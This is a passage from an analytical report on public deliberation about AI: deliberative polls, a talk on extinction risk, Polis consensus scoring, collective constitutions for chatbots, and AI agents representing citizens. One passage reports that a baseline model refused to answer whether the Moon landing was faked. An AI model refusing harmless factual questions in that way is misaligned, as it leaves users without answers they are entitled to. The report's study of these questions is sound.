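
These figures are the participants' changes, before subtracting any change in the control groups. If one person in five switched sides, the margin of error for the effect would be about 7 points in each country. Even if the control groups had not changed, only the rise in Spain would clearly be larger than chance could explain. The average rise across the four countries, 5.5 points, would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Deliberation therefore probably made participants slightly more positive, unless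 the control groups also became more positive.

Participants came to agree more with some criticisms of AI and less with others. Across the four countries, agreement rose most for the statement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data, with gains of more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In Germany, the largest gain was for a statement about privacy risks. Fewer people in every country agreed that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically. People apparently learned about particular faults and still thought slightly better of AI overall.

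Some of the change may have come from trying the technology rather than discussing it. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent between the two surveys, and by at least 7 points in each of the other countries.

A year later, Meta and the Stanford lab brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In several of these countries, many more participants saw benefits in AI afterwards, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. Fewer thought agents that act on their own initiative are intrusive. But participants still wanted to choose what an agent remembers about them, and were less comfortable with agents that work without showing what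 they are doing.

In November 2025, the lab held its first Industry-Wide Forum, backed by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that during the deliberations they became open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it, but it gives no percentages.

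Conditional support of this kind need not involve a change of mind. Someone may refuse to let an AI agent move her money without asking but accept one that needs her approval for every payment, and she may have held both views from the start. Deliberation can bring out these conditions, which a yes-or-no poll question would hide.

### Practical uses and catastrophic risks

The Norwegian researcher Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran a deliberative poll on the possible use of AI to help governments decide where to settle refugees, whom to place in a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. After learning more about these uses, participants were on the whole more supportive of them, according to Stanford CDDRL.

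Earlier studies found that people who know more about AI tend to support it more, but that may be because enthusiasts read more about it. Arnesen and colleagues used a control group, so their result is better evidence that learning itself raises support. However, the participants learned about specific uses, so the result may not extend to AI in general.

People's views shifted in the opposite direction at a Harvard event where they learned about a different subject. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns against building superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for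 another 13.

Before and after a public event, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people chose the same range both times.

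The people who knew the arguments least moved most.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Chose a higher range afterwards | Chose a lower range | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Unlike a deliberative poll, this event had no small groups, no control group and only one main speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate at the start was 50 percent, ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, so they don't represent the public. The lack of a control group matters less than usual because news is unlikely to have changed people's views within an hour. But some people may have felt they should report more worry after listening to Soares, even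 though the survey was anonymous.

People new to AI also seem to have changed their views most at Meta's 2023 forum, where they became more positive. Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, called the shift "especially notable among those previously unfamiliar with AI" in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. By contrast, Field's short texts about the dangers of technology did not clearly change the opinions of AI experts, perhaps because the experts had already heard the arguments.

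The results of the two events are compatible because the questions were different. Someone can think that chatbots do more good than harm and also that a superintelligence might kill everyone. Together, the results suggest that many people have no settled opinion about AI, and that whoever chooses the subject of a discussion has considerable influence over how participants feel afterwards.

### Do people move closer together?

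Learning can change a group's average opinion without bringing its members closer to agreement. If three people rate a proposal 2, 4 and 6 out of 10 and later rate it 4, 6 and 8, the average has risen from 4 to 6, but they disagree as much as before. If they all end at 4 instead, they agree completely and the average hasn't changed.

Fishkin's best-known evidence of convergence comes from a 2019 meeting in Dallas, where 523 Americans deliberated on immigration, health care and other issues, but not AI. Bzdek reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 percent. The parties are unlikely to converge by that much on the pace of AI, because they start much closer together.

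At the 2023 Meta forum, the main division was between people who had used chatbots and people who had not. Non-users were more cautious about the proposals, but Chang and colleagues found that the two groups generally moved towards each other. Some of this may have happened because non-users started using chatbots. In the United States, 40.5 percent of participants had never used one before the forum, and at least 29 percent of those had tried one by the second survey.

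The four countries did not converge on whether AI has a positive impact. The gap between Brazil and the United States was 27.8 points before deliberation and 27.3 after, and the gap between Spain and Germany grew from 9.4 to 13.6. Participants in different countries considered the same proposals but never talked to one another. Users and non-users within a country could talk to each other, and their views moved closer. This fits the view that people need discussion as well as information to reach agreement, though the two comparisons concern different questions.

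Differences between some groups grew after the Harvard event. Beforehand, people who knew the arguments well and people who didn't gave similar risk estimates. Afterwards, people less familiar with the arguments tended to give higher estimates (the correlation between familiarity and estimated risk was −0.25). However, the organisers asked about familiarity only in the second survey, so people who had just heard many new arguments may have understated how much they knew before.

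*Beyond Polarization* (2026), which examined what participants said during deliberation, also suggests that discussion matters. Groups tended to shift towards proposals that their members supported aloud, especially when the members gave good reasons. It made no such difference whether the arguments were new. Deliberation therefore probably does more than supply missing facts, because new arguments would otherwise have mattered more. But the causation could partly run the other way, since members already warming to a proposal would be more likely to speak up for it.

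Some disagreements about AI remain after people discuss them. In December 2024, vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, held a workshop on AI regulation that began with the five statements that had most divided people online. One was that the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Only 30 percent of participants changed their opinion of it, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). That statement is about the proper role of government, and many people have firm views on this that have little to do with AI.

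### Briefings, dropouts and sponsors

A briefing can be fair to both sides of every proposal and still influence the result through what it leaves out. Meta's participants discussed how a chatbot should behave, and the Norwegians discussed three public services. Neither agenda included whether companies should build much more powerful systems. A briefing that covered job losses or loss of control as fully as chatbot settings might have left people less positive about AI. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning participants to different briefings and comparing the results.

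Dropout is a more technical problem. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels, and a third expressed interest. The organisers invited 3,974 of the interested people, and 38.9 percent took part. In the control group, 73.8 percent completed the second survey, which took far less time than a weekend of discussion.

If the people who attended were already becoming keener on AI that autumn, their growing enthusiasm would look like an effect of the forum in this comparison. Chang and colleagues compare the two groups' attitudes at the start. Similar starting attitudes are reassuring, but they don't prove that both groups would have changed in the same way without the event.

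A safer method is to compare everyone who was invited, including those who did not attend, with the whole control group. If the forum moved its participants by 5.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average change among all those invited would be only about 2 points. The organisers could not make this comparison because they sent the second survey only to attendees and the control group.

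The dropouts also weaken the claim that the results apply to whole populations, because the weighting did not correct for interest in AI. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, about 60 percent of participants had used it or a similar tool, probably a far higher share than among the general public.

Sponsors have more influence over the agenda than over the answers. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. The Behavioral Insights Team, a research company that worked with Meta, wrote educational materials for participants, and an outside committee checked the briefing. Charities and academics checked the materials for the Industry-Wide Forum. But the organisers had told companies that the forum would "improve product market fit", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. A company that wants to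 know which agents people will buy has little reason to ask whether it should build them.

Sponsorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since support for AI also rose in the Norwegian study, which concerned public services rather than a company's products. But Fishkin and Siu co-wrote that study and also worked on the Meta forums. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists several more exercises, including one in Taiwan. Because so much of the evidence comes from one laboratory using one method, a repeat by an unconnected team would be particularly valuable. The Harvard result has a similar weakness, because Soares was the speaker trying to persuade the audience and also co-wrote the study that measured whether he had succeeded.

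### What the companies did with the results

Companies have responded mostly by praising the forums and holding more of them. After the 2023 event, the Behavioral Insights Team turned participants' discussions into recommendations for technology companies. Participants widely agreed that chatbots should cite their sources and that users should know when they are talking to one. Those in Spain and Brazil felt strongly that people should not have romantic relationships with chatbots. Meta sponsored another forum the following year and then joined the industry-wide one.

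When Stanford announced the results of the Industry-Wide Forum, Cohere's chief AI officer said they confirmed the importance of the company's existing work on security, privacy and safeguards. A Meta vice president said the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together to make agents responsive to their users. Neither named a product or policy their company would change. Stanford planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies taking part.

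Siu has criticised how companies make these decisions, although she helps to run the forums they pay for. Nearly two years after the forum on chatbots, journalists reported on Meta's internal guidelines for its AI. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) called the reports a reminder that small groups still often decide the rules for AI "behind closed doors".

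## How is agreement found among thousands of people online?

No facilitator can run a discussion in which thousands of people hear one another. Organisers of large online exercises therefore collect short written statements, let everyone vote on them, and use software to find the ones that people with opposing views accept. The software usually finds many. In the main exercise of this kind on AI, though, participants agreed mostly on broad aims, and they agreed less when the organisers asked a narrower question.

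### From votes to a map of opinion

The best-known software for this is Polis, in development since 2012. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who helped to build it, describe a process that runs like this:

1. The organiser writes an open question and usually adds some statements to start with.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can submit statements of their own for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone, which makes it harder to start a quarrel.
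3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the statement's average vote. It leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
4. A method called principal component analysis reduces the table to two dimensions. It finds the two combinations of statements on which people's votes differ most and uses them as the axes of a map. People who vote alike end up close together.
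5. A second method, k-means clustering, divides the people on the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates people best.
6. The software ranks the statements by how far all the groups agree with them.

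The Polis team's first large test was in Taiwan in 2015, when the consultation project vTaiwan asked whether Uber should be allowed to operate. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and 1,238 of them voted often enough to be counted. They formed one group for Uber and one against. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance and regulation to be fair. The anti-Uber group rejected a statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

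The groups shared an aim but still disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough to meet it. The map of their opinions also left out more than 70 percent of the variation in the votes, because its two axes captured only 22 and 6.2 percent.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member would agree with the statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

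score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when a group has not voted yet and prevent division by zero, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the charity that maintains Polis.

Suppose that a conversation has one group of 900 people and one of 100, and that everyone votes on two statements.

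| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80% agree | 20% agree | 74% agree | 721/902 × 21/102 = 0.16 |
| Statement B | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree | 631/902 × 71/102 = 0.49 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but B scores three times as high. If all 100 people in the smaller group opposed a statement, its score would stay below 0.01, even if the other 900 all agreed with it. The designers intended this effect to protect minorities from what they call the tyranny of the majority.

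The score depends heavily on how the software divides participants into groups. A statement with 70 percent support in each of five groups scores about 0.17, hardly more than Statement A, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below one. Scores from different conversations are therefore not comparable.

Multiplying the groups' levels of support can also produce odd rankings. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups, with 70 and 30 percent of the participants, and a statement that 60 percent of all participants approve. If support is 60 percent in both groups, the score is 0.36. If it is 43 percent in the larger group and 100 percent in the smaller one, the score rises to 0.43, although most of the larger group did not approve. One alternative is to score each statement by its lowest support in any group, as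 *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) does. On that measure, the evenly supported statement scores higher, at 60 percent compared with 43 percent.

Missing votes are a more serious problem. Blair and colleagues took complete ballots from two French elections in which voters could approve several candidates, deleted some of the votes, and checked whether each ranking method still produced the same ranking. When they deleted most of the votes in the pattern that Polis would produce, Polis's ranking tended to run opposite to its ranking from the full ballots. In a typical Polis conversation, people cast only about 15 percent of the possible votes. The elections had 12 and 16 candidates, far fewer than the statements in most Polis conversations, so the test may exaggerate the problem. But it is still a good reason not to rely on a statement's exact rank.

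### Why most statements win

People who use Polis agree with most of what they read. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 conversations on many subjects and found that 82 percent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Organisers' opening statements won a majority 70 percent of the time, and participants' statements 84 percent. A Polis conversation therefore normally produces a long list of agreed statements, whatever the subject.

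The software may add to this impression, because for much of its history it has shown popular statements more often. The weight that decides how often a statement appears includes the square of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2). After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted has (11/12)² / (1/12)², or 121, times the weight of one that everyone rejected, if they are otherwise alike. Nobody has to agree with what they see, but participants see a friendlier conversation than the one people wrote. (Before 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug, all statements had an equal chance.)

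The number of opinion groups Polis reports is also uncertain. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number matched Polis's figure in only 70 of 112 conversations. In vTaiwan's later consultation on AI regulation, Polis found five groups, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*. Polis can't report more than five, so opinion there may have been more divided.

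### The Recursive Public

In 2023 OpenAI gave grants to ten teams to test ways of bringing the public into decisions about AI. One team was made up of vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how this team ran Polis conversations with three groups. The international group could raise any priority for governing AI. The other two discussed whether AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should vary with local law and culture.

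| Group | Participants | Statements | At least 70% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, open agenda | 528 | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Taiwan, rights and culture | 212 | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
| Youth network, rights and culture | 327 | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Part of the international group's agreement comes from vague statements. Participants voted 77 to 3 that "we need to educate" people about the benefits and limitations of generative AI, and 83 to 4 that civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community should have a part in global regulation. Both statements are broad enough that a company opposed to every binding rule could agree with them. Each majority also rests on fewer than 90 votes, in a group of 528.

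Participants also agreed on more specific points. They thought that countries were already in an AI arms race and that somebody should stop it. They wanted a permanent global forum on AI regulation but rejected a global agency to supervise AI development. However, a forum without powers might not stop an arms race.

Self-selection probably explains some of the rest. The team recruited the international group through social media, emails and newsletters, including one from an effective altruism group in London. About half of its members worked in or around AI, half lived in Britain, and roughly two thirds were men. Such a group may agree more than the public would. But the youth group was self-selected too, from a network run by Chatham House, and it agreed on very little.

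The wording of the question can't be the whole explanation either, because Taiwan's group discussed the same question as the youth group and agreed far more often. It may have helped that the Taiwanese shared a country, while the young people came from many. Perhaps the Taiwanese also wrote broader statements. The groups voted on different lists of statements, so nobody can separate these explanations. Putting the same 50 statements to all three groups would have been a better test.

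The youth group also agreed more than the figure of 2 in 51 suggests, if shared rejection counts as agreement. Of those who took a side, 79 percent rejected having ChatGPT answer differently on women's rights in different countries. Yet 58 percent thought that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions. Some of them must have accepted local variation in general but not on women's rights.

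About 40 people in Taiwan then met in person, and the results were similar. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an AI's answer is biased, but they argued about who should. Most wanted users to be able to switch between versions of an answer, but they disagreed about whether AI should adapt its answers to the country. Devine and colleagues conclude that agreement on broad questions about AI may break down over narrower decisions.

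### Rules for chatbots

In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI. A model compares possible answers with a written list of principles, its constitution, and training makes it more likely to give the answers that fit them best. Anthropic's own staff had written the existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

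Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. They admitted only people who had at least read about generative AI or discussed it. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers turned them into a constitution as follows:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements that no constitution could put into effect. This left 275. One that they removed was that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.
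2. They ranked the rest by Polis's consensus score, using the two opinion groups that the software had found.
3. They took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 percent support in each of the two groups.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

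About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and balance, plain answers, and adapting to people with disabilities. Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's concentrated on preventing bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. It also answered awkward factual questions more often. Asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public had also asked for impartiality. On political survey questions, the answers from the model with the public's constitution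 were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises this process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the score let either opinion group block a statement, though a minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not. If 50 people in a group of 700 all opposed a statement that the other 650 supported, that group's estimate would still be 0.93.

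Participants also voted only on individual statements, never on the finished constitution. If seven principles each have 85 percent support, it is possible that nobody accepts all seven, because a different 15 percent could reject each one. In practice the groups rejecting each principle surely overlapped much more, but the votes do not show how many people would have approved the whole document. The researchers left it to the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

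Anthropic kept the final say over Claude's constitution. The model with the public's constitution was an experiment, and the company did not adopt that constitution for Claude. It did add one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in March 2024.

OpenAI used a different procedure in its collective alignment work, published in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contested questions, then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. OpenAI changed some of the passages they disagreed with and left others as they were, so here too the company decided which objections to act on.

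Both projects, like Meta's forums, were about how a chatbot should treat its users. Polis could in principle host a debate about limits on AI development, because anyone can submit a statement proposing a limit. But Small and colleagues advise against leading questions such as "Should we ban all guns?" and acknowledge that the method is poor at ranking alternatives. Like polls on one policy at a time, Polis would not show whether people preferred a pause or compulsory safety standards.

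### AI that drafts the agreement

Polis analyses only the votes, not the meaning of the statements, so somebody still has to read and summarise hundreds of them. Language models can do this in minutes. Devine and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude sort the youth group's statements into three themes and count the votes for and against each. They reported that Claude's summary closely matched their analysts' summary.

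However, the AI's counts can't be right, because disagreements across the three themes add up to 203, while 207 people disagreed with the statement about women's rights alone. A reader who saw only the summary could not have spotted the mistake, though models have improved greatly since 2023.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, worries that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreement and may report a consensus that participants never reached. If 200 people in 10,000 object to a transport plan because of its effect on one neighbourhood, a summary may put their objection under "community impact" or omit it. The Computational Democracy Project likewise warns organisers about "the danger of engineering false consensus". Weinberg suggests showing participants how the AI classified their contributions, so that they can object.

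The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, helps small groups write a shared statement on an issue. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that the better argument should decide public questions. Each member writes down an opinion, a language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members see the draft predicted to rank highest overall, criticise it, and receive a revised version.

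The researchers tested it on thousands of people in Britain. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The preference was modest, at about 56 percent. Some people may have liked the machine's statements for their fluent style, and a well-written compromise can still be vague. However, real people read the final text and could reject it.

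### Simulated citizens

Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use AI agents, which they call pluralistic agents, to represent people. Each agent interviews a person about an issue, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts the policy. One person could have a say in far more decisions this way, including ones that involve technical or confidential material.

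The researchers first tested the idea without people. In 1,000 discussions, AI agents representing invented Americans wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Real people would be unlikely to agree so completely, and the researchers switched to a task that forces disagreement, in which the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

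In nearly 6,000 of these budget discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude, and none of these factors is a good reason for one citizen to count for more than another.

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget and rated them out of 10.

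| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued their own case with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then let an agent argue for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

People liked being represented by an agent better than leaving everything to a single AI, but they liked speaking for themselves best. Anthis and colleagues report that, on one of their three measures of satisfaction, agents closed 68 percent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. Their published effects imply about 58 percent on the direct comparison in their table and 40 percent on ratings given during the discussions. On fairness, agents closed 82 percent of the gap.

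Most participants said their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Participants split evenly when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among people, which the study did not include.

In all three processes, the other four people were invented, so the resulting budget was an agreement between one real person and several pieces of software. The study can't show whether five real people would have accepted it. An invented citizen can't consent to a policy, has no interests that a bad one could harm, and will never complain about the result. Even a perfect prediction of what real people would accept is not their consent, just as a friend's correct prediction that you would sign a contract doesn't mean you have signed it.

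An agent that represents a real person is in a better position, because that person can authorise it, correct it and reject what it agrees to. But the person is absent when the arguments are made, so they have less chance to reconsider. Participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 points on average after direct discussion and by 13.9 points after agents had spoken for them. The difference is small, perhaps because everyone else in the discussion was simulated in both cases.

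Simulations could still help organisers find confusing questions or obvious objections before they invite anyone. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them. A simple safeguard would be to let the people the agents represented vote on the finished policy.

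## Can the whole world be consulted about AI?

A few companies in a few countries build the AI that people use nearly everywhere. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A teacher in Lagos whose pupils write their essays with an American chatbot can't vote in American elections and doesn't sit on the company's board. She can vote in Nigeria, but the Nigerian government doesn't decide how the company trains its next model. There is no world electorate, and no world government to carry out its wishes.

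So far, organisers have questioned samples of people online and brought governments together at the United Nations. Some also want a global citizens' assembly, but one on AI is still at the planning stage.

### A thousand people online

The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that helped Anthropic draft a constitution with the public, runs a series called Global Dialogues. It held seven rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to its *How the World Lives with AI*. An eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth that AI creates.

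Prolific, a company that pays volunteers to take part in research, finds the participants. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, Prolific's own account, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

1. Prolific divides the world into regions and gives each one places in proportion to its population. A region with 8.5 percent of the world's people gets 8.5 percent of the places.
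2. Where it has many volunteers, it also balances them by sex and country. Elsewhere, the places go to whoever comes first from any country in the region.
3. Participants spend about half an hour on Remesh, an online discussion platform. They write in one of seven languages, and the software translates their answers for everyone else.
4. They answer some questions in their own words and vote on answers that other participants have written.
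5. Software uses these votes to predict how far the whole group would agree with each answer, and ranks the answers accordingly.

*‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) calls this kind of software a collective response system, because the participants supply both the votes and the options. Participants can raise reasons that no pollster would have thought to list. But a figure such as "62 percent agreement" with a written answer is partly a prediction, and outsiders can't easily check it because Remesh keeps its method private. Voting on a stranger's answer also involves much less exchange than a discussion.

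### What participants wanted

In 2025, 55 percent of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34 percent trusted the companies that make them. Fifty-three percent expected AI to improve their community's well-being, while 55 percent expected it to make good jobs harder to find. Participants came closest to endorsing a limit when they discussed children. More than 80 percent thought AI was a valuable educational tool, yet 73 percent wanted adults to actively discourage children from becoming attached to it.

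The project's best-known finding is that 58 percent of people trust chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. Banks instead reports that 58 percent trust their chatbots and 30 percent trust their representatives. If Banks is right, the share who trust chatbots but not their representatives could be anywhere from 28 to 58 percent, because nobody knows how many trust both.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the eighth round. Participants imagined that AI could do most tasks and chose between a society that guaranteed everyone a job and one that guaranteed everyone an income. Fifty-two percent chose jobs and 39 percent chose income, a gap too large to be due to chance. The best-rated arguments for jobs, which concerned purpose and social connection, got 59 to 60 percent agreement, and those for income, which concerned freedom, got 62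 percent. An undecided person's answer that both sides had a point got 72 percent. The project doesn't specify whether the same people rated all of these answers.

Participants seemed to contradict themselves about whether people should receive cash or public services. When asked what they would want if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services for their community and 10 percent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9 percent chose government grants or better public services.

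The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Fifty-six percent of respondents distrusted their government, and corruption was the most common worry about such a fund. This explanation is plausible, but the questions also differ, because a community deciding what it needs is in a different position from a distant fund deciding whom to pay. Someone could want her own city to run free clinics and still prefer that a fund in Geneva send cash.

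Participants agreed more about who should run the fund. Sixty-nine percent wanted a large representative council in charge once the fund had reached global scale. Only 34 percent wanted the council's members chosen mainly by election, while 48 percent wanted expertise to come first, so many participants apparently did not take "representative" to mean elected.

### Sixteen people per country

The eighth round averaged 16 participants per country. Even a random sample of 16 would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so if half of a country's participants preferred jobs, the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Some countries may have supplied only one or two people. A region with 8.5 percent of the places would have about 88 participants and a margin of about 10 points. But in regions where Prolific has few volunteers, most of the 88 could come from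 a single country.

The most striking contrasts come from groups of this size. Ten percent of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 75 percent of participants in Indonesia. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 65 points. But the project looked for its sharpest divisions among many religions, regions and age groups, and a search through enough small groups will find some extreme results. A new round could test whether the gap holds.

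The sample's makeup is a problem as well as its size. The participants were volunteers with reliable internet access, 67 percent of them were under 35, and 98 percent encountered AI at least weekly. About 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity, are not online. The Global Dialogues therefore mainly show what connected young adults in many countries think. A sample with more older people might have favoured guaranteed jobs more strongly, since 79 percent of participants aged 56 to 65 agreed with some of the harshest judgements on guaranteed income.

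The Collective Intelligence Project says that the eighth round was not a nationally representative poll and aimed only to give an overview of regional patterns. In its annual report, however, it inaccurately describes its participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

The project also invites companies, governments and charities to submit questions, so the agenda partly reflects what its partners want to know. The findings it has highlighted are about jobs, trust, companionship and wealth. None is about a pause or a ban, though the method would allow questions about either.

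### Governments in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a similar name but mainly consults governments and organisations. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts who report to the Dialogue. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and people from over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

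The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* split the first high-level debate into two hours for governments and one hour for everyone else, including companies, universities, charities and technical bodies. Every government has an equal seat, which matters to countries that had little part in earlier talks on AI. But each delegate speaks for a government that may not have consulted its citizens, and no seat is reserved for people chosen by lot.

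Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. According to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, governments ranked help with building AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is useful evidence that officials and the organisations around them disagree, but not evidence of public opinion. ITU also describes the call for the process to continue, made in more than 500 submissions, as an "area of consensus". That is about a third of the submissions, though the rest may not have mentioned the matter.

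The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice on civilian uses of AI. It cannot make rules, and the two ambassadors who chair each session write a non-binding summary. In Geneva the chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first is that AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks. Governments could accept this whether they want AI development to slow down or speed up.

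The second session will be on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its chairs have the slightly stronger task of consulting governments and agreeing on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more, though the General Assembly may decide during the review whether it continues.

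### A citizens' track

On the day the Geneva session opened, a group of researchers and campaigners published a white paper with a plan to give ordinary people a place in it. Davies, who wrote the paper with three colleagues, summarises it in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. They want communities around the world to hold their own assemblies on AI, and the organisers of international talks to create "docking points", fixed places in the process where officials hear the results and respond to them.

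Suppose the chairs of the 2027 session asked whether AI companies should have to let outside inspectors test their models. Under this plan, assemblies in, say, Nairobi, Lyon and Manila would discuss the question in their own languages. A central office would compile the results, and some members would present them at a dedicated session in New York. Governments would reply, and the office would send their replies back to the assemblies. Without this formal link to the UN, the assemblies could still publish their conclusions, but no one there would have to read them.

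The white paper draws on more than 80 earlier exercises, which involved over 200,000 people in more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026). These exercises show that people can discuss AI in many settings, but linking their discussions to international decisions is new and therefore the least tested part.

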